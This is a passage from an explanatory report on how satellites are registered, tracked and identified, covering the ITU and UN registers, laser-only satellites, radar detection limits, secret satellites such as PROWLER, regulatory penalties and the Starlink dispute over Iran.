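| What its operators gain | Priority and protection from interference | Very little |
| Who checks | The Bureau, against the rules and sometimes the real orbit | UNOOSA, for channel and form |
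| What happens to unused entries | The Bureau can cancel them | The question does not arise |
| Typical fault | Satellites that do not exist | Missing satellites that do exist |

Operators press their governments to file with the ITU because they could otherwise lose their frequencies to a competitor. They usually lose nothing if a satellite is missing from the UN register. By 2023 the register lacked roughly 1,450 satellites that were or had been in space, while Rwanda's ITU filing alone listed more than 300,000 satellites that were not in space.

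Most paper satellites are in published filings that await coordination. The Master Register should be more accurate, since its entries have to meet the seven-year deadline. The ITU's *Space Networks Regulatory Hub* publishes separate lists of networks in use, suspended networks and constellations subject to milestones. Those lists are a good starting point for finding out what is actually in orbit.

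The two registers are hard to check against each other because the ITU lists networks and the UN lists objects, often under different names. The satellite that China first offered as proof of CentiSpace-2 was called Weili Space-1 S3, and the two satellites for Germany's COURIER-3 were called Kepler-6 and Kepler-7. Within certain limits, a government can also count satellites from one system toward another's milestones. The state reporting to the ITU can also differ from the one reporting to the UN, as could have happened with the Latinsat satellites.

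Efforts to link the registers have so far been mostly educational. The ITU and UNOOSA held a joint online workshop on June 4 and 5, 2025, to explain both procedures to regulators and diplomats. In *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle*, Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell (2025) set out the steps of both procedures together, from the first plans to the end of the satellite's life. They want operators to work out which country will register the satellite when they prepare the ITU filing. That would help with the disputes over responsibility described in the previous section, because the governments would have to talk years before launch.

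A shared reference number would be more useful. If each UN entry named the ITU network, and each ITU deployment report gave the satellite's international designator, an outsider could match the two lists in minutes. The ITU already collects launch details for constellations under the milestone rules, so this would add little work. It would not reveal satellites that a state had kept off both lists.

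Allison thinks the UN could learn from the ITU, which revises its rules every few years, while the Registration Convention has stayed unchanged since 1975. More frequent revision would probably make the Convention clearer. But it wouldn't give operators a reason to care about registration, and the ITU's success seems to come mostly from giving them one.

### Satellites that communicate only by laser

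The ITU's rules cover radio, which its treaties define as electromagnetic waves below 3,000 gigahertz. The English definition describes this limit as arbitrary, and governments copy that wording into their own rules, as in the Jamaican Spectrum Management Authority's *National Frequency Allocation Table 2024* (2024). The infrared lasers that carry data between satellites operate at roughly 200,000 gigahertz, so they need no ITU filing.

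ITU members have considered procedures for laser links, but their 2012 conference left the rules unchanged. Henri (2013), who ran the ITU's space department when he wrote *And to Consider Possible Procedures for Free-Space Optical-Links*, explains that the rules exist to prevent interference, and nobody had shown that laser links interfere with each other. A typical beam spreads by about 10 millionths of a radian, so it is only about 10 meters wide after 1,000 kilometers. The members kept the power to regulate higher frequencies later, under a 2002 resolution.

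That decision made sense for managing interference, but it also removed a source of information. Suppose a satellite sends and receives everything by laser through a second satellite, which relays the data to the ground by radio. Only the relay needs an ITU filing, because only it uses radio. So no government has to publish the first satellite's orbit in the ITU's circular, no competitor reviews it, and the Bureau never asks whether the satellite is where its owner said it would be.

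Listening would not help much either. Outsiders can often pick up a satellite's radio signals from the ground, but *FCC Regulation of Satellite Laser Communications* (2026), an article on the space-industry blog New Space Economy, points out that laser links between satellites are harder for third parties to detect or attribute. An eavesdropper would have to be almost directly in the beam.

Few operators would give up radio altogether. A laser terminal has to point very precisely, which is impossible while a satellite is tumbling after launch or a malfunction, so most systems keep a radio for first contact, commands and emergencies. SpaceX's planned computing constellation will use lasers for most of its traffic, but the company has also asked for radio frequencies. Even a weak backup radio brings a satellite under the ITU's rules. An owner who wanted to avoid the ITU's records would have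 to omit the radio and accept a higher risk of losing the satellite, or carry an undeclared one and hope not to need it.

National licensing covers more than the ITU does, though how much depends on the country. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to authorize and supervise private space activities, regardless of the wavelength a satellite uses. A country that licenses satellites themselves, and not just their radios, would review a laser-only satellite like any other.

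The United States is less well placed because the FCC's authority comes from regulating radio. The FCC could still question the company that owns the relay satellite if that company needs an American license. New Space Economy suggests that the FCC require applicants to disclose their laser links and which other operators' satellites those links can reach. In its July 2026 order, the FCC also opened a consultation on links between American-licensed and foreign-licensed satellites. A laser that reached the ground in the United States would also involve the Food and Drug Administration, for the safety of the laser, and the FAA, for the safety of passing aircraft.

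If the relay and its ground stations were foreign and the satellite were launched abroad, an American-owned, laser-only satellite with no camera would fall into the same gap as the silent satellites that worried Braun and Sims. Its launching States would still have to register it with the UN, but if they didn't, there would be no ITU filing or FCC application to reveal the omission.

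## How objects are detected, tracked and identified

A satellite that its owner has kept out of every official record still reflects sunlight and radar pulses, so strangers can notice it. Finding out whose it is and what it does takes more work. Observers have to:

1. *detect* the object, which means noticing that something crossed a radar beam or a telescope's field of view
2. *keep its orbit*, by observing it often enough to predict where it will be next
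3. *name* it, by matching it to a particular satellite from a particular launch
4. *learn its function*

Claims about what radar can see often refer only to detection, not tracking. NASA counts small debris with two research radars, HUSIR in Massachusetts and Goldstone in California. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026), below 1,000 kilometers HUSIR detects pieces of about 5 to 7 millimeters and Goldstone detects pieces of 2 to 3 millimeters. But both radars point in a fixed direction, so a piece crosses the beam too quickly for them to measure its orbit precisely. Since mid-2024, HUSIR has detected a cloud of debris below 500 kilometers that matches no known breakup, and NASA is still looking for the source. Working Starlink satellites also overload Goldstone's receiver and show up in its data as small debris.

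### How small an object radar can detect

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to an object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each trip weakens the signal by the square of the distance R, so the power that returns falls as 1/R⁴. The same object at twice the distance returns an echo one-sixteenth as strong.

The echo also depends on the object's *radar cross-section*, σ, which is the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. For a metal ball much wider than the radar's wavelength λ, σ is simply the area of the ball's disc, πr². Once the wavelength is longer than the ball's circumference, the waves mostly pass around it. For that case, *On the detection and tracking of space debris using the Murchison Widefield Array* (2013) gives the formula:

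σ = 9πr²(2πr/λ)⁴

The echo from a small object is therefore proportional to d⁶/λ⁴, where d is its diameter. Halving the diameter cuts the echo by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Because of the 1/R⁴ rule, this reduces the radar's detection range by a factor of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. A radar that can just detect a 10-centimeter ball at 2,000 kilometers can detect a 5-centimeter ball only out to about 700 kilometers.

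This steep loss helps explain the traditional threshold of 10 centimeters. Many older tracking radars use wavelengths of around 70 centimeters. At that wavelength, the formula gives a radar cross-section of about 29 square centimeters for a 10-centimeter ball and less than half a square centimeter for a 5-centimeter ball. Halving the wavelength makes a small object's echo 16 times stronger.

NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives 10 centimeters as the general limit for routine tracking by the US military network. The network's newer Space Fence radar, which began operating in the Marshall Islands in March 2020, can track much smaller objects. The U.S. Space Force attributes this partly to the radar's high frequency, and therefore short wavelength. According to Secure World Foundation's *Space Situational Awareness*, the radar can track marble-sized objects in low orbit, but not continuously,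 because it is a single site and objects soon pass out of view.

Commercial radars are catching up more slowly. LeoLabs' *Radar Fact Sheet July 2025* (2025) lists four radar types, three of which are for objects above 10 centimeters. The fourth, Ranger, is meant to track debris above 2 centimeters but was still in development.

| Radar | Smallest objects | What it can do with them |
|---|---|---|
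| US military network, routinely | About 10 cm | Keep their orbits |
| Space Fence | Marble-sized | Track them, but not continuously |
| LeoLabs' main radars | About 10 cm | Keep their orbits |
| LeoLabs' Ranger, in development | About 2 cm | Track them, if it works as planned |
| HUSIR and Goldstone | 2 to 7 mm, below 1,000 km | Count them and estimate their orbits |

Radars built for other purposes may also help detect objects in orbit. *Detecting space objects with Earth-observation radar satellites* (2026) reports finding satellites and debris in data from Sentinel-1, whose radar points down at Earth and picks up objects that cross its beam. One of the two search methods did not use the catalogue, so it could in principle find an unlisted object. But a crossing gives only the object's distance, its speed toward or away from the radar and the time it spent in the beam, so someone else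 would probably have to observe the object again to establish its orbit.

### How well radars tracked the first Swarm satellites

The FCC refused to license the four SpaceBEEs because they were thinner than 10 centimeters, so their launch became an accidental test of whether satellites below that threshold could be tracked. Swarm (2020) counted how often the military network updated their orbits during the eight months after launch, and compared the counts with those for two full-size cubesats from the same rocket. Swarm also hired LeoLabs to track the satellites, and LeoLabs reported the results in *Trackability and Detectability of the SpaceBEE Satellites* (2018).

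| Satellites | Size | Military orbit updates per day | Passes on which LeoLabs detected them | Radar cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four SpaceBEEs | Quarter cubesat | 2.15–2.30 | 70–75% | 0.11–0.13 m² |
| STEP Cube Lab | Full cubesat | 2.12 | 67% | 0.10 m² |
| Fox-1D | Full cubesat | 2.12 | 58% | 0.05 m² |
| Two AeroCubes, in a higher orbit | Half cubesat | Not compared | 44–48% | 0.11–0.14 m² |

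The SpaceBEEs were at least as easy to track as satellites several times their size. LeoLabs typically knew their positions to within 60 to 120 meters, slightly less precisely than those of the full-size cubesats. One SpaceBEE was tracked less accurately than the others, with an error of more than a kilometer about 17 percent of the time.

The SpaceBEEs returned surprisingly strong radar echoes. Each had a radar cross-section about 12 times the area of its largest face, which measures 0.01 square meters. LeoLabs thought that the satellite's long radio antenna probably produced most of the echo on its radars. Swarm had fitted and publicized special reflectors to improve tracking, but they were designed for much shorter wavelengths than LeoLabs used. A satellite of the same size without a long antenna, perhaps one that communicated by laser, could be much fainter on radar. A plain 10-centimeter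 ball would return about one-fortieth of the SpaceBEEs' echo at a wavelength of 70 centimeters.

Swarm paid for the LeoLabs study and had an interest in the result. LeoLabs also gave the SpaceBEEs high priority and already knew roughly where to look. The count of military updates shows how often the network issued an orbit but not how accurate the orbit was, and small satellites may need more frequent updates because air drag affects them more. Still, the two data sets came from separate radars and agree, so they are good evidence that radars could track these satellites. They are weaker evidence that anyone would have found one without knowing about the launch.

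### Satellites that nobody can tell apart

Shared launches make satellites harder to identify because a rocket may release dozens of small satellites within minutes, and at first they travel close together. Breaking Defense's *AST, Kayhan, LeoLabs team to demo capability to reduce Space Force satellite* (2025) described a demonstration by three companies that wanted to shorten the time between a satellite's release and when the Space Force could reliably track it.

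The Space Force can track every object from a launch without knowing which satellite is which. In December 2018 an Electron rocket put 11 American satellites in orbit, along with two rocket stages. The Space Force tracked all 13 objects and recognized the stages. It also knew that five of the other objects were NASA's Albus and four other satellites, but not which was which, so the catalogue listed none of those five satellites by name.

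The United States compiles its UN registrations from that catalogue, so an unnamed satellite can be missing from the UN register too. McDowell estimated that the register lacked 28 American satellites launched in 2018, nine from 2019 and one from 2020, mainly because of the shared launches. Several more seemed to be missing for 2021, although the United States had not yet filed all of that year's documents. Counts of unregistered satellites measure the identification problem only indirectly, so the fall after 2018 may not mean that the Space Force had solved it. Three satellites from a January 2021 launch were still in the catalogue without even being listed as American.

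McDowell objected that the Convention requires a state to register the satellites it has launched, even if the military cannot identify them in orbit. His objection seems right, because the United States knew that it had launched Albus and could have registered it without knowing which of the five objects it was.

McDowell also gives an example of satellites that went uncatalogued even though nobody was hiding them. The Space Force decided not to catalogue a group of tiny ThinSats, released from a Cygnus cargo spacecraft, because they fell back to Earth after a few days.

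An object can stay unnamed for years. Satcat's *OBJECT A, 55009* lists an object from a Falcon 9 launch on January 3, 2023, that still had only that placeholder name in 2026. Its orbit and rocket are public, but the entry doesn't identify its owner.

### Testing the public catalogue

CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)*, a public version of the US catalogue, listed 35,211 objects in Earth orbit on November 15, 2026. It classed 32,337 as tracked, 818 as having restricted orbits and 2,056 as lost. Most of the lost objects were debris, but 97 were satellites. Only nine objects in the whole list were of unknown type.

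The catalogue ran out of five-digit numbers on July 11, 2026. The traditional format for sharing orbits has no room for a sixth digit, so anyone whose software reads only that format will miss every object numbered since then.

The total also leaves out objects that the network has observed but not catalogued. NASA puts the number of trackable objects at about 50,000, but the catalogue held only a little over 34,000 in August 2026. Many of the rest are probably small pieces whose orbits are uncertain or that nobody has traced to a launch.

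Astronomers have checked the public catalogue of orbiting objects by photographing whatever passed overhead. *Serendipitous Detection of Orbital Debris by the International Liquid Mirror Telescope* (Hickson, Ailawadhi and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of 515 images taken over ten nights in October and November 2022 with a four-meter telescope in India that always points straight up. The team found 83 streaks left by orbiting objects. For each night, they calculated which sunlit objects in the catalogue should have crossed the view, then compared their times, positions and directions with those of the streaks. They matched 43 streaks but not the other 40 (48 percent).

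That result doesn't mean that half of all satellites are missing from the catalogue. With only 83 streaks, the true share of unmatched objects could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 59 percent. A streak would also go unmatched if the object was catalogued with an inaccurate orbit or if its orbit was secret. Secret orbits are too few to explain most of the 40 unmatched streaks. The trackable but uncatalogued objects could explain many more.

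The telescope could not follow the unmatched objects, so Hickson and colleagues had no orbits for them. They also didn't know how fast the objects moved across the sky, so they could not calculate how bright the objects were. Some of the 40 could have been satellites, but the images can't show how many.

*Enhanced detection and identification of satellites using an all-sky multi-frequency survey* (Grigg, Tingay and colleagues, 2024) describes a radio survey made with two prototype stations for SKA-Low, a radio telescope under construction in Western Australia. The stations collected 1.6 million images of the whole sky over almost 20 days of recording. The researchers subtracted images taken 40 seconds apart, which removed most of the background and kept whatever had moved. They then compared the signals with the predicted positions of catalogued objects, identifying 152 satellites and finding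 a likely mistake in a name. When they tested the method with artificial signals, it recovered about 93 percent of the passes and misidentified fewer than 1 percent.

The catalogue listed one of the transmitting objects as a spent Pegasus rocket stage from 1993, but a rocket stage is unlikely to be broadcasting 30 years after launch. Amateur radio observers had already compared radar cross-sections and concluded that the signal came from OXP-1, a satellite from the same launch, and that the catalogue had apparently swapped the two. The signal makes their explanation more convincing. The error lasted three decades, although nobody seems to have been concealing anything.

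Grigg and colleagues also detected at least ten passes that matched nothing in the public catalogue. There may have been more, because their automatic search covered only the positions where the catalogue predicted an object. Secret American satellites could have made some of these passes, and a single satellite could have made several.

The same stations picked up radio noise from Starlink satellites that did not come from their antennas. Grigg and colleagues suspect it came from the propulsion or other onboard electronics. A satellite that communicated only by laser might leak similar noise even without a radio transmitter. The leak could help observers find the satellite but would not identify its owner.

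Another way to test a catalogue is to compare it with a second one. In *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, Rovai (2026) compared CelesTrak's list with McDowell's and counted the disagreements about whether an object was still in orbit. Two programs built with different methods both gave 932, but the correct figure was about 220.

The programs agreed because both used the same definitions, which were based on a misreading of McDowell's status codes. For example, if a record ended when a spacecraft docked with another, both programs counted the spacecraft as still in orbit, even if it had later landed. Rovai's first correction gave 261, which was also wrong. When he asked AI models to write an independent check, 72 of 75 attempts reproduced the original mistake. These findings come from one project, and Rovai does not claim to know how common such failures are.

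The corrected result is fairly encouraging, since the two catalogues disagreed about only 0.3 percent of the roughly 69,000 objects they share. But both rely heavily on US military tracking, so an object that the military missed or chose to leave out would probably be absent from both, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### PROWLER

The best-documented case of a satellite deliberately left out is PROWLER, which the United States is believed to have launched from the space shuttle Atlantis in November 1990. The main evidence comes from the amateur satellite tracker Ted Molczan. Molczan (2011), in *Unknown GEO Object 2000-653A / 90007 Identified as Prowler*, put the case together from several pieces:

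- *The launch.* The United States acknowledged one satellite from the secret shuttle mission and catalogued two rocket stages with it. That type of satellite used only one separate stage, so the other one had no explanation.
- *The discovery.* On July 31, 1998, Ed Cannon, an observer in Austin, Texas, noticed an unknown object near geostationary orbit that flashed brightly every 46 seconds. Observers lost it, then found it again in 2000.
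- *The leak.* In 2004 NBC News reported that the mission had also launched a stealthy satellite called Prowler, which had maneuvered close to Russian communications satellites.
- *Elimination.* By early 2010, amateurs and a Russian-led network of observatories had accounted for every satellite and rocket stage that any government acknowledged sending to that region. Cannon's object was still left over.
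- *Brightness.* An unnamed source told Molczan that PROWLER used a common commercial design, the HS-376. He compared 99 observations of the object with 134 of known HS-376 satellites and found almost the same average brightness.
- *The orbit.* The object drifts back and forth over the Western Hemisphere, out of Russia's view. Nearly all the other known objects that drift around that point are abandoned satellites.

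Molczan called this a strong circumstantial case, which seems fair. Elimination alone would not have been enough, because eight other bright objects also had no known launch. The brightness comparison depends on the unnamed source, and Molczan noted that quite a few other satellites and rocket stages are about as bright. The orbit and the unexplained rocket stage strengthen the identification, but he had no official admission.

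The satellite's purpose is less certain than its identity. NBC's sources described a satellite for inspecting other satellites. The Federation of American Scientists page *PROWLER* describes one that located radio transmitters on the ground, originally to help find mobile strategic targets. Molczan's observations of the dead satellite can't show which account is right, or whether both are.

If Molczan is correct, the public took eight years to notice PROWLER and about 20 to identify it. Its mission had probably ended by the time Cannon saw it. Molczan did not know whether the Soviet Union had detected it earlier. In 1990 the US government was practically the only public source of precise orbits at that height, so it could hide a satellite from the public by not listing it. The amateurs and the Russian-led network have since made that much harder.

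### Spacecraft labelled as debris

A government can also list a satellite under a false description. McDowell's table *Unregistered Satellites* includes two secret American maneuvering spacecraft, 2012-048P and 2015-058R, which the United States catalogued as debris and did not register with the UN. The United States registered four others in the same series, but as debris.

The first of these launched from California in September 2012 on the same rocket as another satellite, 2012-048A. Amateurs photographed the pair soon after launch. *Capturing a flaring NOSS duo (NOSS 3-6)* (2018) describes video taken on August 30, 2018, in which the two were still flying together and briefly flared in the sunlight. A loose fragment has no engine, so over six years it would almost certainly have drifted away from the other satellite.

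This evidence is firmer than that for PROWLER because the object is in the catalogue and anyone with a sensitive camera can check how it behaves. Observers call these pairs NOSS, for "naval ocean surveillance system", because they think the satellites locate ships by their radio signals. Flying in formation would suit that purpose but doesn't prove it.

Despite the observations, the public tracking site N2YO still classified 2012-048P as satellite debris in 2026, on its page *USA 238 DEB*. The orbit on that page came from the amateur observer Mike McCants.

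CelesTrak counts 211 pieces of debris with restricted orbits. Most are probably ordinary fragments and discarded parts from secret launches, but the catalogue does not show which, if any, are working satellites.

### How much amateurs can establish

Amateur observers work with ordinary equipment and share their measurements on a mailing list called SeeSat-L. Boing Boing's *Interview with Ted Molczan, citizen satellite tracker* (2011) reports that one of them, Greg Roberts, found the X-37B, an American military spaceplane, within days of its launch into a secret orbit in March 2011.

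Observers usually guess a new satellite's orbit from its launch and from earlier satellites of the same kind, then watch where it should pass. In September 2025, *unid ( ofeq sat )* (Fetter, 2025) described a search for an Israeli Ofeq satellite along a search orbit that McCants had calculated. One object passed higher in the sky than expected, and a later one followed a path that looked more like an Ofeq orbit. Fetter advised readers to use the first object's figures with caution.

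Experienced observers can fail to identify even well-known satellites. In *Tracked COSPAR 2003-054A Or C (Corrected)*, Phillips (2025) reports seeing one satellite in November 2025 where he had expected a pair. Its position fit either one, and he asked his colleagues which it was. He added that it might have been another satellite that happened to pass at the right time.

On this evidence, somebody will very probably notice a large object in low orbit within days or weeks. A computing satellite would be especially hard to miss because of its brightness and heat. We don't know how many satellites have never been found, but the best-known exception to quick detection, PROWLER, was in a much higher orbit at a time when few outsiders were looking.

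Observers rely mostly on the launch to establish who owns an object, because detecting the object reveals little about its owner. Molczan considers launches almost impossible to conceal. The launch was enough to attribute Kosmos-2600 to Russia. When several customers share a rocket, the launch only narrows the owner down to those customers, and someone still has to match each object to one of them. If an owner denied that an object was theirs, the tracking data alone might not prove otherwise.

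An object's function is usually the hardest thing to establish. Observers can rule out many possibilities by measuring its orbit, brightness, maneuvers and radio signals. Such measurements showed that 2012-048P was not debris, but they were consistent with two quite different accounts of PROWLER.

### Beyond geostationary orbit

Coverage weakens with distance, especially for radar. Under the 1/R⁴ rule, an object 36,000 kilometers away returns an echo about 1.7 million times weaker than the same object at 1,000 kilometers. Telescopes lose less because the sun lights near and distant satellites about equally, so distance weakens the light only on its way from the satellite to the telescope. A satellite at 36,000 kilometers therefore looks about 1,300 times fainter than it would at 1,000 kilometers. At the distance of the moon, the radar echo would be about 13,000 times weaker than at 36,000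 kilometers, and the reflected sunlight about 110 times weaker.

Commercial radar barely covers geostationary orbit and beyond. LeoLabs lists tracking there as research and development. The Space Force began building a deep-space radar site in Australia in May 2023, the first of three.

Just over a hundred objects in the public catalogue have orbits that extend well beyond geostationary orbit, according to *A dynamical coherency gate for state recovery* (Stivi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025). Trackers observe them only sporadically. These objects may take days or weeks to circle Earth, and the moon's gravity gradually changes their paths. Their published orbits can be wrong by tens of kilometers, compared with a few kilometers at most for typical objects in low orbit.

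NASA's OGO-1, a scientific satellite launched in 1964, shows how long such an object can go missing. Its orbit took it about 150,000 kilometers from Earth. The public catalogue contains no orbits for it between about 1971 and 2001, although NASA never tried to hide it. Early calculations predicted that it would re-enter by the early 1980s, but it stayed in orbit until August 2020.

Asteroid hunters now find some of these objects by accident and keep a list so that they don't mistake them for asteroids. Project Pluto's *Assorted artificial satellite pseudo-MPECs* includes several unidentified objects. One, about half a meter across, circles Earth every 3.7 days and may be hardware from Vela, a series of American satellites built to detect nuclear tests. Another, found in an orbit of about 80 days, is listed as unknown.

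## What follows when a breach is found

Once observers have found a satellite and traced it to an owner, the consequences depend mostly on whether the owner needs something that a government or a supplier can refuse. A company can lose its license, its customers or its place on a rocket, but a government that launches its satellites on its own rockets has much less to lose.

The Registration Convention provides for no penalties, inspectors or court. If a state doesn't register a satellite, or announces, as Russia did in 2026, that it will not register a whole class of them, other parties can object, but the treaty gives them no further recourse. The available sanctions come from national law, the radio rules and diplomacy.

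| Sanction | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and license conditions | A national regulator | The operator must be within its reach |
| Refusal of market access or of a launch | Regulators and launch companies | Another country or launcher may say yes |
| Loss of an ITU filing | The Radio Regulations Board | Covers late or unused frequencies, not other breaches |
| Diplomatic protest | Any government | The other government can ignore it |
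| Claim under the Liability Convention | A state that has suffered damage | Without damage there is nothing to claim |

The table is ordered from strongest to weakest for a breach that has not yet hurt anyone. After a serious crash, a liability claim could become the strongest. Until then, the Liability Convention may slightly discourage registration, because an entry in the UN register helps a future victim prove whose satellite it was.

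A country can lose an ITU filing if it doesn't bring the satellite position into use on time. Australia asked for two more years to bring a geostationary position into use because its operator's new satellite, Optus-11, was running four years late. The Board refused because the operator had knowingly chosen an unproven design, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The deadlines fall in May 2027 and January 2028, but the satellite isn't due in position until 2029. Unless the operator finds a substitute, Australia could lose its claim to the frequencies it filed for.

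The Board can also take away part of a filing. In November 2026, Peter B. de Selding reported in Space Intel Report that the ITU had given the satellite company Open Cosmos more time for its broadband network but had cut the constellation by half. Operators face these losses for being late, but they do not lose their frequencies for launching without a license or because their government never registers a satellite with the UN.

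### Whether the fines deter anyone

A penalty should deter an operator that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where *p* is the chance that someone catches the operator and makes it pay, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the operator expects to gain by breaking the rule.

Swarm's penalty was $900,000, or $225,000 for each of its four satellites. *How Satellite Startup Swarm Returned to Space After an Illicit Launch* (Pressman, 2018) reports that the FCC's enforcement staff first proposed about half that amount, but several commissioners insisted on more. Via Satellite reported that Swarm could pay over five years, which would somewhat reduce the penalty's real cost.

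Michael O'Rielly, one of the four commissioners, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that even the higher sum was "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior." He expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent.

Swarm's later sale seems to support him. SpaceX bought the company in 2021 for $524 million, mostly in stock, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that The Information repeated. The penalty was about 0.17 percent of that price.

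That comparison relies on hindsight. In January 2018 nobody knew that SpaceX would buy Swarm, and a startup with four tiny prototypes could easily have failed. The price also covered Swarm's staff, technology and licensed network, most of which it could have built without the illegal launch. *G* should be what Swarm expected to gain by flying in January instead of waiting for permission. That was perhaps several months of testing, plus the cost of pulling the satellites off the rocket. No public estimate of this gain exists.

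The penalty is better judged against Swarm's funding at the time. Swarm raised $25 million in February 2019, two months after the settlement (Capacity Media, *SpaceX swarms into the internet of things with nano sat takeover*), and nearly $28 million in total before its sale (Howell, *SpaceX to scoop up Swarm Technologies for satellite internet project*). If most of the remaining $3 million came in before the launch, the penalty was close to a third of what Swarm had raised when it decided to launch. A founder who expected a penalty that large would probably have thought hard before launching.

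But Swarm apparently did not expect to pay the penalty. Pressman reports that Swarm told the FCC its lawyers had advised that it might get authorization after the launch. Given that advice, Swarm would have expected a penalty close to zero, so almost any gain would have justified going ahead. After the settlement, lawyers would find it much harder to give the next company the same advice, which is a reason to think the settlement deterred more than its size suggests. Tim Farrar, a satellite industry consultant whom Pressman interviewed, also thought the publicity would deter others.

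The FCC's other well-known satellite penalty was smaller. In October 2023 it announced a $150,000 settlement with DISH over EchoStar-7, the agency's first enforcement action over space debris (FCC, 2023). DISH had promised to retire the satellite 300 kilometers above the geostationary arc but ran short of propellant and left it about 122 kilometers above, according to TV Technology's *FCC settles with DISH over space debris*.

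A rough calculation puts the speed change needed to climb the missing 178 kilometers at about 6.5 meters per second. Geostationary satellites typically use around 50 meters per second a year to hold their position, so the missing propellant equals about seven weeks of service. An operator that deliberately used up that propellant would probably earn more than $150,000 from seven weeks of television. DISH may instead have misjudged how much was left, since it discovered the problem three months before the planned retirement.

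For a company like Swarm or DISH, *p* is high but *F* is low, at least if *F* counts only the fine. The larger threat is that the regulator will refuse future licenses. Suppose a company expects its network to be worth $20 million, and a violation creates a 10 percent chance that the regulator will refuse to license it. The expected loss is $2 million, more than twice what Swarm paid.

When a state leaves its own satellites off the register, the probability of detection, *p*, can be close to 1. Russia, for example, told the UN what it was doing. But the penalty, *F*, is zero under the Registration Convention, so the expected penalty is also zero, and better tracking would not change Russia's calculation. Other states could penalize the omission in other ways, such as by ending cooperation, but they would have to care enough about a missing register entry to accept some of the harm themselves.

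If no state claims a satellite, *p*, the probability of a penalty, falls to zero, even when everyone can see the object. Someone has to detect the satellite, connect it to an owner, and find a government willing and able to act, so *p* is the product of three chances. If those were 95, 50 and 20 percent (invented figures), *p* would be about 9.5 percent, and a $900,000 fine would deter only an operator that stood to gain less than about $86,000. Better detection would help very little in this example. Raising the chance of detection from 95 to 100 percent would add about $4,500 to the expected penalty, while doubling the chance of finding a government to act would double it.

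### Starlink in Iran

The Radio Regulations Board has spent more than three years on a dispute over Starlink terminals in Iran, even though it knows who the operator is, which governments are responsible and what it wants them to do. Terminals are the small dishes that customers use to connect to SpaceX's Starlink network. The satellites are licensed, but a terminal is a radio transmitter, so under the ITU's rules it needs permission from the country where it operates, and Iran has not given it.

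Iran complained to the Board in March 2023. Iran later said that people were importing terminals illegally and using them with subscriptions registered to addresses abroad, according to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*. The Board sent most of its requests to Norway, which had made the ITU filings for the satellite systems involved. Those filings listed the United States as an "associated administration".

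In late 2023 the Board found that providing the service in Iran was "in direct contravention" of the radio rules, and it asked both governments to have the terminals disabled immediately. It did not accept that SpaceX had done enough by forbidding such use in its terms of service.

Both governments objected that SpaceX could not practicably check the location of every terminal, and that Iran had not produced evidence of the terminals it was complaining about. SpaceX had disabled the ones that Iran identified. The Board replied that Starlink was already showing users in Iran a warning in English and Persian, so the system could evidently locate them. It also noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area.

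The Board has much the stronger case on the facts, but the legal question is closer. Under the relevant ITU resolution, governments are to limit unauthorized terminals "to the extent practicable" and cooperate in stopping them. The Board conceded that a duty to use every available means, such as locating terminals and switching them off remotely, was only implied. Norway would not force SpaceX to act without an explicit rule, and the United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate.

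The United States' obligations were also unclear for a time. In late 2025 the Board decided that an associated administration has no obligations under the Radio Regulations, which seemed to leave only Norway responsible. But in March 2026 it noted that the United States had made its own filings for satellite systems that support Starlink. It therefore asked both countries to comply, and strongly urged them to have SpaceX disable the terminals immediately.

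At the same meeting, the Board found that Norway had broken its obligations but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies. Iran asked for a suspension again that summer. By then neither Norway nor the United States was replying, and the ITU summary of the July decisions records the same findings and requests, and the Board's continued lack of authority to suspend the frequencies.

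Earlier on the July agenda, the Board had cancelled the frequencies of a Chinese network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered a request and two reminders to show that the satellite was still working. Norway lost nothing by ignoring the Board, because the Radio Regulations let the Board remove frequencies that nobody can show are in use, and Starlink is clearly in use.

Iran also used diplomacy. During protests in January 2026, its ambassador in Geneva asked the head of the ITU for immediate steps against Starlink, claiming that "terrorist groups" were using it to coordinate sabotage, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) reports that Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador on October 4 and said that Norway had still taken no effective action.

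In Iran, using or owning a satellite terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing one can bring up to five years, Vesti.ru reported in October, citing Al Jazeera. When a satellite network ignores a country's rules, the country may find it easiest to enforce them against its own residents.

Norway and the United States probably have political reasons not to help Iran cut off its critics, so the case is not a pure test of the ITU's weakness. De Selding reported in January 2026 that Uganda got illegal Starlink terminals switched off in 24 hours. SpaceX may have had more to gain from a good relationship with Uganda than with Iran, because it could hope to sell the service legally in Uganda.

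American interests might change too. In late November, Dunya News' *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces* (2026) relayed a report that SpaceX staff had linked two unauthorized uses of the network to Iranian efforts against American forces. SpaceX denied that Iran had used Starlink, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026). If the US government believed the report, it would have a stronger motive to police terminals in Iran than any Board statement has given it.

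The Board plans to report the problem to the ITU's 2027 conference, where member states could make the duty explicit or give the Board the power to suspend. Agreement may be hard to reach because other governments could later use that power against a state's own operators.

### Why most operators comply anyway

Most satellite operators apply for licenses and follow them, even though fines are small and rare, because they depend on others at nearly every stage. They need a rocket, and after the Swarm affair both Spaceflight and Rocket Lab said they would not fly unapproved satellites. They need customers and investors, who may avoid a company that could lose its license. Many also need insurance, which licensing authorities often ask about.

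Satellites also need ground stations to receive their data. A large station is hard to hide and needs the host country's permission to transmit. When the FCC ordered Swarm to stop transmitting, the four satellites became commercially useless. That order was arguably a stronger sanction than the $900,000 penalty, and the FCC could impose it immediately.

Some of these pressures are weaker than they sound. Despite the scandal, investors gave Swarm $25 million two months after it settled, and SpaceX later bought it. Insurance matters less for a cheap satellite, because its owner can accept the risk of losing it. Control over ground stations works best when there are few of them. Iran has told the Board that it cannot find all the Starlink terminals on its territory, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous.

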